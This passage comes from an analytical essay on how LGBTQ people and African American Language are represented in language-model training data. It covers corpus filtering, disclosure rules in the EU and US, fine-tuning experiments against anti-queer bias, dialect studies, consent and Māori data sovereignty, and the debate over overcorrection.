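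The 0.07% figure shows that AAL is scarce in C4 but not why. The 42% figure alone might suggest that the blocklist is to blame, but AAL would be only 0.11% of the corpus without it. A breakdown by website could show whether the AAL comes from personal blogs or lyrics sites, which neither figure does. All three levels leave out pages that the crawler never reached, and the last two depend on the unreliable dialect classifier.

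Dodge and colleagues also released the data itself. Google had already released the code for rebuilding C4, but they note that running it costs thousands of dollars. They host versions with and without the blocklist, as well as a 1.4-trillion-token version filtered only by language.

### Open corpora and closed models

Dolma is a good example of what a developer can disclose. Soldaini and colleagues give the number of documents and tokens from each source, including 89 billion tokens from Reddit, and say that the web pages come from 25 Common Crawl snapshots taken between 2020 and 2023. They also report how much text individual filters flagged. For example, a rule that removes paragraphs that don't end in punctuation flagged 22.7% of the characters. They released their filtering software and the corpus, so Deas and colleagues could look for African American Language (AAL) in it and Thaler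 and colleagues could count its gendered words.

Soldaini and colleagues found that the developers of GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Claude had disclosed little or nothing about the models' training data, not even its size.

Stranisci and Hardmeier looked for descriptions of harm-reduction filters in 55 technical reports and sorted what they found into eight types:

- using only trusted sources, such as Wikipedia
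- starting from selected documents, such as pages linked on Reddit
- quality filters
- toxicity classifiers
- rules, including word lists
- blocklists of web addresses
- human review
- an internal safety policy

The last type can contain very little information. Google's report on Gemini describes removing harmful content "based on our policies", so readers can't tell what Google removed. Another ten models, including Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2, are listed as having no description. GPT-4 is also on that list, though its system card mentions using classifiers and a word list to reduce erotic text.

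Stranisci and Hardmeier describe a rise and fall in openness. The developers of early models such as BERT didn't consider harmful content. Later ones documented their filters and assessed their own data in detail, often using datasheets. More recent reports still use such templates, but with generic statements. For example, the report on Google's Gemma mentions only "heuristics and model-based classifiers".

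This account is plausible, but the survey supports it with examples rather than a yearly count of reports. The survey also took most of its models from leaderboards. If commercial models have come to dominate those leaderboards, the decline could be partly due to a change in which developers the survey covers. Some developers have remained open, including those behind Olmo 3 and Apertus.

The newer reports on closed models still give little detail about training data. According to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, OpenAI and Google described the training data only very briefly in their model cards for GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section of about a page on training data and process. *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, a news article on the two later models, lists training data among the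 things Anthropic did not disclose.

Companies publish tests for bias, but these examine a model's output rather than its training data. Of the 23 tests that Shieh and Monroe-White reviewed, 14 used public benchmarks. In one of the others, Google checked whether PaLM 2 used the right pronouns in translations. Shieh and Monroe-White class this as a test of harm to people with binary genders, so it wouldn't reveal problems with a pronoun such as "xe".

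Meta published counts of identity terms in Llama 2's training data in 2023, which shows that a large company can release figures on its corpus. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta do not seem to have published similar counts for their current flagship models.

### The European Union's public summary

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, including large language models, to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form they must use. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before the duty began. A company that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million,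 whichever is higher.

The notice gives several reasons for the requirement, mostly to do with copyright and personal data. One is directly relevant here. The Commission hopes that businesses building on a model will be able to assess the diversity of its data and take steps against discrimination. The form does little to make this possible, as a comparison with Dolma shows:

| | Disclosed for Dolma | Required by the EU form |
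|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | 3.06 trillion tokens | One of three ranges |
| Mix of sources | Tokens from each source | Not required |
| Filters | Software and rules | General description of measures against illegal content |
| The text itself | Free to download | Not required |

The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. BookCorpus and Olmo 3's training mix would both fall in it, although Olmo 3's mix is more than 4,600 times as large.

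Two fields mention demographics. In the first, a developer should describe features such as the "demographic specificities" of the data, but only where the information is readily available, relevant and practicable to provide. A developer that has never counted mentions of transgender people therefore has no figure to report. This could discourage counting, since a company that did count might have to disclose the result.

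The second field is for describing text that a developer crawls itself, including the text's demographic characteristics. It doesn't apply to ready-made public collections such as Common Crawl, for which the developer mainly has to give a name and a link.

The list of websites could be more useful. Large companies must name the top 10% of the domains they crawled, ranked by amount of content, so a reader could look for Black newspapers or queer magazines. Personal blogs would be harder to find because the form uses addresses like "example.com". All the blogs hosted on Blogspot could appear as a single entry, which wouldn't show whether the Black lesbian blogger's was included.

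The form could yield nearly identical summaries for C4 with and without its blocklist, even if the filtered version had lost over a third of the documents classified as AAL. Both versions fall in the same size range and come from the same Common Crawl snapshot. The blocklist targets offensive words, most of which are legal, so a developer might not have to mention it under measures against illegal content. The form also explicitly exempts selection meant to make a model more capable, which seems to cover quality filters.

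### What companies have filed

The prospect of enforcement seems to have led companies to publish summaries of their training data. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched in January 2026 for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, four days before enforcement began. By early December, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, had listed 80 summaries across all developers in its index, *GPAI Training Transparency*, and believed that another 46 models should have had one.

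The lab grades summaries on how clear and complete they are (transparency) and on whether people could use them to act on their rights (usefulness). These are some of its grades:

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
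| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |

A good grade doesn't mean that a reader can learn how a group is represented in the data. Blankvoort and colleagues based the grading system on 242 checks, including whether the company has given its contact details. They gave Bria, an image model, an A for usefulness but noted that its developer had relatively little to disclose because it used only licensed data.

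The most relevant disclosure that Blankvoort and colleagues describe came from the developers of Bielik, a Polish model, who used an optional field to mention that their data included Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian, two minority languages in Poland. Developers can therefore use the form to describe minority text, though Bielik's didn't say how much there was or what it was about. Microsoft, by contrast, answered a question about Phi-4's data sources by stating that it follows the law on personal information. Blankvoort and colleagues weren't sure that Microsoft meant the document containing this answer as its official summary.

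The larger companies' summaries lacked basic facts in August. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no developer had named the websites it crawled, although the form requires this. Most developers mentioned Common Crawl without saying which version they had used. If researchers knew the version, they could count identity terms in the raw text, though they still couldn't tell what the company had filtered out.

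One summary can also cover more than one model. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) applies to that model and "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". The Commission requires an update if new training data materially changes the summary, but a change in the amount of text about queer people would probably not alter any of its answers.

### American rules

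California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points (a range is enough), and whether the data includes copyrighted or personal information. Developers must also disclose whether they cleaned or modified the data, and why.

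That last requirement is broader than the EU's because it isn't limited to illegal content. A developer using C4's blocklist would have to disclose that it cleaned the data, but could describe this as removing offensive text without examining whose text it removed. The law doesn't require a count by race, sexuality or dialect, so neither it nor the EU form would show readers how a group is represented.

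Federal purchasing rules concern a model's behaviour more than its data. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which directs agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Companies can show neutrality by disclosing documents such as system prompts, specifications and evaluations, so the order doesn't require them to publish anything about their training data.

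The order could still affect disclosure indirectly. Its examples of ideological bias include manipulating "racial or sexual representation" in a model's output, so a company that wants federal contracts might avoid publicising efforts to add text by queer people or people of colour. This is speculation, and there is no clear evidence that it has happened.

### Reasons for secrecy

Developers have commercial reasons to say little. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons for not detailing how it had built the dataset. Finding a good mix of data takes many expensive experiments, and a rival could copy the result if the company disclosed it. The Commission partly accepts this argument, and designed its form to protect exactly how companies curate data. While the EU was preparing the form, Open Future (2024), which campaigns for more openness, argued that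 trade secrets shouldn't serve as a "blanket justification" for withholding information.

Developers also withhold their sources because of copyright, since a list of sources can become evidence in a lawsuit. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, and the AI Accountability Lab found that none of the summaries published by August mentioned data sources involved in current lawsuits. Open projects face the same risk and leave material out. Soldaini and colleagues, for example, avoided Books3 because of the legal cases about it.

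Privacy is a good reason not to release some text, especially for queer people. A public copy of an old forum post could out someone who has since deleted the original. Soldaini and colleagues filtered personal information from Dolma because they planned to release the corpus.

None of these reasons justifies withholding totals. The share of documents that contain the word "lesbian" doesn't identify any person or website and would be of little use to a competitor. Meta published such figures for Llama 2 while keeping its sources vague. A likelier obstacle is that counting takes some work, brings a company no obvious benefit, and could produce an embarrassing result.

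### What GLAAD asks for

GLAAD, an American organisation that campaigns for fair portrayals of LGBTQ people, addressed this secrecy in June 2026. GLAAD's *Build for Everyone* makes five recommendations to AI companies:

- represent LGBTQ people accurately in training data and post-training
- prevent automated agents from discriminating
- keep people involved in content moderation
- protect users' privacy
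- work with outside experts, including by giving researchers access to data

The first and fourth could seem to conflict, since a company can't easily check who is represented without information about people's identities. GLAAD treats users and training text separately. It wants companies to avoid inferring users' sexuality and to work with community organisations on choosing training text.

The report mostly gives evidence about what models write. It cites a 2024 study for UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency, in which Llama 2 produced negative content about gay people in about 70% of cases and GPT-2 in about 60%. Both models are long out of date. GLAAD acknowledges that its main findings on stereotyping concern models from around 2024, and argues that companies' secrecy prevents outsiders from determining whether newer ones have the same problems. That goes a little too far, since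 researchers can test a new model's output without seeing its data. But they can't tell whether the developer changed the corpus or only trained the model not to show what it had learned.

In April 2025, GLAAD asked Meta's Llama 4 about "unwanted same-sex attraction", and the model listed conversion therapy, which major American medical organisations condemn, among the approaches that some people explore. Meta had just announced that its AI would present both sides of contentious issues. The answer could therefore have come from that policy rather than from a shortage of accurate text about conversion therapy.

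GLAAD's evidence about the training data itself is mainly general statements that LGBTQ representation can be sparse or biased, and one researcher's preliminary finding that mentions of queer people tend to be more negative. Its request for data access is therefore easier to defend than its request for better representation, because access would let researchers find out what is missing.

GLAAD may eventually grade AI companies. Axios' *GLAAD warns AI could deepen anti-LGBTQ bias* notes that GLAAD's first report on social media, in 2021, described the problems, and that its later reports graded the platforms. To grade training data, GLAAD would have to define what it means for a dataset to "meaningfully reflect" LGBTQ people, but *Build for Everyone* gives no measure or target for this.

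## Would more text help, and do the communities want it?

Further training on text about queer people makes language models less likely to prefer anti-queer stereotypes, but it often overcorrects. Researchers have tried it only on fairly small models. Much less evidence supports changing filters or giving scarce text more weight. Black Americans in one survey mostly wanted mainstream English in formal settings and a choice elsewhere, and Māori speakers have kept recordings of their language from companies.

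### Tweets and news articles

Felkner and colleagues used WinoQueer, their test of anti-queer stereotypes, to see whether more text would help. A neutral model would score 50 on the test. They trained one copy of each of 16 models further on about 119,000 American news articles about LGBTQ issues, and a separate copy on 4.3 million tweets. Each collection had about 4.1 million sentences.

| Result across 16 models | Before | After news | After tweets |
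|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 66.5 | 57.2 | 49.5 |
| Average distance from 50 | 16.5 | 9.2 | 7.5 |
| Models below 50 | 0 | 4 | 8 |

The average of 49.5 makes the tweets look like an almost perfect remedy. But half the models ended up below 50 and half above, so their errors cancel out. The second row, which follows from the models' individual scores, is a fairer summary. By that measure the tweets did better than the news by less than two points, and they brought a model closer to neutral in ten cases out of 16. (The paper gives the average falls as 10.3 and 18.0 points, but one model's row contains an error. The correct figures are 9.3 and 17.0.)

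Felkner and colleagues conclude that text by queer people works better than news about them by outsiders. That may be true, but the experiment can't isolate the effect of authorship. They found the tweets by searching for hashtags and anti-transgender bill numbers, so the collection probably includes tweets by straight allies and some spam. Tweets are also more informal than news. A better comparison would use tweets on the same subjects by people who aren't queer, plus a set of unrelated tweets to show how much any further training changes the score.

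Training reduced stereotypes about LGBTQ people in general the most, and those about non-binary and asexual people much less. One small model, BLOOM-560m, became more biased after training on news text, and its bias score rose from 65.1 to 73.9.

The extra training doesn't seem to damage a model's other abilities much. In an earlier version of the experiment, *Towards WinoQueer* (Felkner, Jang and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models could still work out which words in a passage refer to the same person or thing. The largest loss was 1.8 points.

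Much of this text is about legislation, so a model trained on it might learn to bring up politics whenever a character is queer. That would add to the narrowness that Ghosal and colleagues found. WinoQueer wouldn't detect it, so a model with a low score could still have this problem.

### Larger models and German text

Menke and Hagendorff (2025), in *PRIDE*, repeated the news experiment on three newer models with seven to eight billion parameters. They used LoRA, a low-compute method that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of added parameters, here about 0.04% of the model's size.

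| Model | Gender identity, before and after | Sexual orientation, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 74.8 → 58.8 | 70.5 → 43.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 86.8 → 44.1 | 79.4 → 44.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 74.9 → 21.1 | 65.2 → 33.8 |

Gemma started 25 points above neutral on gender identity and finished 29 points below it. Menke and Hagendorff call this over-correction and suggest that better training settings might reduce it. Llama's average improved, but its score for the word "transgender" rose from 80.5 to 84.7.

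It is unclear what a very low score means. Gemma now assigns a higher probability to most of these insults when they are about cisgender people. Learning this isn't useful, and it doesn't show that the model has learned anything true about transgender people.

*Evaluating and Mitigating Anti-LGBTQ Biases in German and Multilingual Language Models* describes a similar trial with eight models. The training text was 2,208 posts from queer-friendly servers on Mastodon, a social network, and recent articles from a left-wing newspaper. The average score fell by 9.6 points on stereotypes that 103 German-speaking queer people had reported. It fell by only 1.3 points on a German translation of WinoQueer, where one model got 17 points worse.

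Even the larger fall overstates the improvement, because several models started near the neutral score of 50 and ended well below it. The models' average distance from 50 shrank only from about 12.5 points to 9.8. The two tests also give conflicting results for the same trained models, so a developer could report success or failure depending on which test it ran.

### Blocklists, audits and weights

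Removing C4's blocklist would restore about 30 million documents, but according to counts by Deas and colleagues, the dialect classifier labels only about one in 180 of them as African American Language (AAL). Restoring them all is therefore a poor way to get more AAL. It makes more sense to sample what a filter deletes and restore only the harmless part.

An audit by group can't supply text that nobody posted, but it takes comparatively little work. A developer would run a filter on texts of known origin, such as interviews with AAL speakers and comparable interviews with speakers of White Mainstream English (WME), and compare how many of each it deletes at the threshold they plan to use. Deas and colleagues recommend that developers of models for medicine and law make sure their sources and filters keep representative AAL. They also want AAL included in the benchmarks that developers use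 to choose their data.

Reweighting means making the text a developer already has count for more. If a group's text is a share s of the corpus and each document counts w times, its new share is

ws / (ws + 1 − s).

Including each African American Language (AAL) text in C4 ten times would raise AAL's share of the dataset from 0.07% to about 0.7%, but it would also repeat every advertisement and song lyric among those texts.

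*Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey, states that resampling, reweighting and synthetic data improve fairness. But in simulations reported in *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026), reweighting shifted errors onto smaller groups, especially those in which the outcome being predicted was more common, and overall accuracy didn't reveal the change. As a hypothetical example, if a group is 5% of the data and its error rate doubles from 10% to 20%, the overall error rate rises by only half a percentage point. The simulations didn't involve language models, so they are more useful as a guide to what to check for than as a prediction of what would happen.

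Another option is to change what training tries to minimise. Ordinary training lowers the average loss, so a group that supplies 0.07% of the text has almost no influence on it. Distributionally robust optimisation, in its usual form, instead lowers the loss of whichever group the model currently serves worst:

minimise over models θ: max over groups g of L_g(θ).

*RobustDebias* (Gandhi, Singh and Hegde, 2026) adapts this method to fine-tuning BERT models and reports significantly less bias with little loss of performance. But the method requires each text to be labeled by group, which for AAL would mean relying on a dialect classifier that is wrong more often than not.

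### What happened when volunteers chose the sources

ROOTS, which the BigScience research project released in 2022, is the best-known attempt to build a corpus with the people it represents. It covers 46 human languages, and volunteers nominated and documented the sources of about 62% of the text. The rest came from web pages, and fluent speakers helped set the filters for their own languages. BigScience used ROOTS to train a family of models called BLOOM.

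BLOOM did no better than other models on anti-queer stereotypes in English. Felkner and colleagues report that its three versions scored 65.1, 73.3 and 72.2 on WinoQueer, while three versions of Meta's OPT, which relied more on existing web collections, did better, scoring from 57.0 to 61.3. The two families differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that curation increased the bias. BigScience's volunteers were mainly trying to cover more languages, and good coverage of Yoruba or Vietnamese teaches a model little about queer people in the United States. A corpus that queer people curated to reduce these stereotypes might do better, but ROOTS can't show that.

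### Dialect text from a set of rules

Synthetic text could avoid the need to take people's posts. In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) tested it alongside real text. They first trained three open models on about 20 million tokens of speech and writing from 18 varieties of English, including those of Jamaica, Nigeria and India. For some versions, they then used software to rewrite standard answers using lists of dialect features, to imitate Australian, Indian and Northern British English.

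None of these targets was AAL, but one of their tests was a standard benchmark rewritten with AAL features. These are the scores for the versions that received ordinary instruction training, with no synthetic dialect, after the real text:

| Model | Original | After the real dialect text | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 56.1 | 50.3 | 65.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.2 | 38.8 | 43.8 |
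| Gemma 3 4B | 52.8 | 42.3 | 43.7 |

More varied English lowered all three scores at first. Only Qwen clearly improved in the end, and its gain came after the instruction training, so the dialect text may not have caused it.

The synthetic text changed how the models wrote, and human judges recognised the results as dialect. But rewarding models for dialect features counted by software worked poorly. When Painter and colleagues tried this with some versions, the method that optimised most strongly for the reward produced the fewest recognisable features. A list of grammatical rules evidently leaves out much of what makes someone sound like they come from a particular place, such as Leeds.

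*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* reports a remedy that needs no new training text. The researchers found a direction in a model's internal numbers that separates AAL from standard English, then shifted the numbers along that direction as the model generated text. This made the models match the user's dialect more often, and the improvement was about twice that of the best alternative. The approach won't help with AAL expressions the model hasn't already learned from its training data.

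### Understanding AAL and imitating it

A chatbot can understand a question in AAL and answer it in WME. The case for models understanding AAL is much stronger than the case for them writing in it. A Black patient who describes a symptom in AAL needs the model to understand her, but she may not want it to imitate her speech.

Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, surveyed 104 Black Americans about the language they want from LLMs in seven situations. Respondents tended to prefer mainstream English in formal settings such as work email. They were more open to African American Language (AAL) in casual settings, where many wanted to be able to turn it on manually. Automatic detection was more acceptable for text messages than elsewhere.

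Another 228 Black Americans rated text from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 and Mixtral without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. On average, they found most of it neither mocking nor offensive. Sandoval and colleagues conclude that the models' AAL was as authentic as transcripts of real speech.

The ratings also suggest that models may exaggerate AAL. Raters scored texts from −2 to 2 on whether they contained features of AAL, giving real interview transcripts 0.18 and GPT-4o mini's continuations 1.18. The higher score arguably makes the model's text a caricature, even if a friendly one, and Sandoval and colleagues acknowledge that some speakers could find it excessive. Raters leaned slightly towards calling Llama's continuations of tweets mocking.

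*Finding A Voice* (Finch, Paek and colleagues, 2025) found less enthusiasm for AAL. Twelve students at one university, all regular AAL speakers, rated written conversations in which a chatbot used standard English or a low, medium or high amount of AAL. Standard English scored best on every quality, including trustworthiness and suitability for the role, and the high setting scored worst. The high setting relied heavily on respelling words to show pronunciation, at more than three changes per turn.

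Deas and colleagues cite this study as showing that African American users prefer chatbots that write in WME. The study did find this for text, but when eight students listened to spoken versions in a second test, they preferred an African American voice to a standard American one. The most successful chatbot combined that voice with standard English wording.

The two studies are more consistent than they first seem. Four of the five kinds of conversation that Finch and colleagues used were customer service, shopping, healthcare and education, which are mostly the formal settings where people in the larger survey also preferred mainstream English. But Finch and colleagues' participants were only twelve students, who read other people's conversations, so the study can't establish what millions of AAL speakers want.

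Caricature can also be flattering, in which case it would appear as an improvement in a sentiment score. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models asked to write in AAL wrote stereotyped, extremely positive accounts of Black people's upbringings, with melodrama and stock characters.

### Consent and outing

Collecting more text from a community can harm the people who wrote it. Deas and colleagues warn that gathering African American Language without its speakers' consent could increase privacy risks and spread false ideas about how they talk. Language models sometimes reproduce passages of their training data, so a private remark in an obscure forum could reach strangers.

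Collecting queer people's writing adds another danger, because a corpus of their posts, unlike one of ordinary web pages, identifies everyone in it as queer. To seek out writing like the Black lesbian blogger's post about her water heater, a developer would first have to work out that she is Black and a lesbian, then record this. Removing her name may not protect her, since a search for one distinctive sentence could lead back to her blog.

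William Agnew, an organiser of the group Queer in AI, says in Carnegie Mellon University's *How Should AI Depict Marginalized Communities?* that automation could worsen abuses such as outing and deadnaming (calling a transgender person by a name they no longer use). A model trained on both old and new pages about someone could give the old name to anyone who asks. Agnew also thinks everyone who publishes online should be able to opt out of training datasets.

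Researchers can lower the risk by sharing links to posts instead of the posts themselves. Other people then have to download the text again, so they don't get anything its author has deleted. But the collection also becomes harder to rebuild over time. When Menke and Hagendorff tried to rebuild the two WinoQueer collections, they recovered 54% of the linked news articles and none of the tweets, because Twitter had closed its access for academics. Deleting a post also has no effect on a model that has already learned from it.

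Harrison Apple, who founded the Pittsburgh Queer History Project, is stricter about consent. Apple screens old nightclub videotapes with their donors in the room, because the tapes "weren't made for a peer-to-peer digital public". People can't be present whenever a language model uses their writing, but a developer could ask a forum's members before copying their posts.

### Māori control of speech data

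Indigenous data sovereignty is the principle that an Indigenous people should govern data that comes from them. For Māori, it means that anyone who uses Māori data must follow Māori standards and laws, according to *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (2024). A network called Te Mana Raraunga campaigns for this right.

The best-known case began in 2018, when Māori speakers recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days. *Power to the People?* (2022) notes that this was enough to build tools such as speech recognition. That made the data valuable to companies too, and the community had to take explicit steps to keep them from getting it. They argued that sharing the recordings would let outsiders with no connection to the language shape its future. They wanted Māori people to carry out, and directly benefit from, any project that used the data.

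The principle still allows research. *The Development of a Labelled te reo Māori-English Bilingual Database* (2022) describes a dataset that researchers developed in consultation with Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster that also builds speech technology. Under the dataset's Kaitiakitanga licence, the researchers are guardians of the data, not its owners. *Tackling Bias in Pre-trained Language Models* (2023) adds that Māori should have a large part in governing AI systems, and that nobody should turn Indigenous data into a commodity at the community's expense.

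If a corpus contains little Māori because its speakers have withheld it, scraping more would override their decision. Withholding it may leave general chatbots worse at Māori than they could be, and some speakers might prefer a better chatbot. But a developer can negotiate for access, which isn't possible once the recordings are public.

### Have developers already overcorrected?

Some critics think the bigger danger now is too much correction. Their usual example is Google's Gemini, which in February 2024 answered requests for pictures of German soldiers in 1943 with images that included Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people and explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people without accounting for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. President Trump's 2025 executive order on "woke AI" uses a similar example.

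Text models also support the objection. Törnberg's 19 models favoured applicants with Black and Arab names, GPT-4o mini marked nearly everyone as queer on a form, and Gemma scored far past neutral on WinoQueer. Some researchers build overcorrection into their tests. Huang and Somasundaram (2024), in *Mitigating Bias in Queer Representation within Large Language Models*, counted every objection to "he" or "she" in a sentence as correct. Their system objected in 321 of 500 cases, compared with 165 for GPT-4o alone. A program that objected to every "she" would get full marks by that standard, though most women would find its objections absurd.

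But most of these failures came from later tuning or the tests, not from adding varied text to a pretraining corpus. Google described a general push towards diversity that ignored context. Better historical text and pictures would, if anything, help a model learn that a German army unit in 1943 should look different from a hospital ward in London today. Overcorrecting for names also hasn't helped people who write in AAL, whom the same 19 models rated as less hireable.

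Gemma's result is harder to dismiss because it came from the kind of text advocates want more of. It suggests developers should add such text in moderation and test for overcorrection as well as the original bias.

Critics also doubt that a corpus should match population shares, and they are right that these are a poor target. Matching them would require far more AAL than its speakers publish, and would treat Māori text that its owners withhold as a shortage to fix. Critics could also argue that a model should learn from what people have written, and that anyone who adjusts the proportions is substituting their own politics for the record. But no developer trains on the record in its original proportions, because filtering and repetition change them.

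A more defensible target is how well a model serves each group. It should understand a question in AAL about as well as the same question in WME, and give a gay tenant with a broken boiler the same help as anyone else. Developers can test both without knowing any author's race or sexuality, and a model could meet the standard for a group with only a small share of the corpus if the text were good enough.
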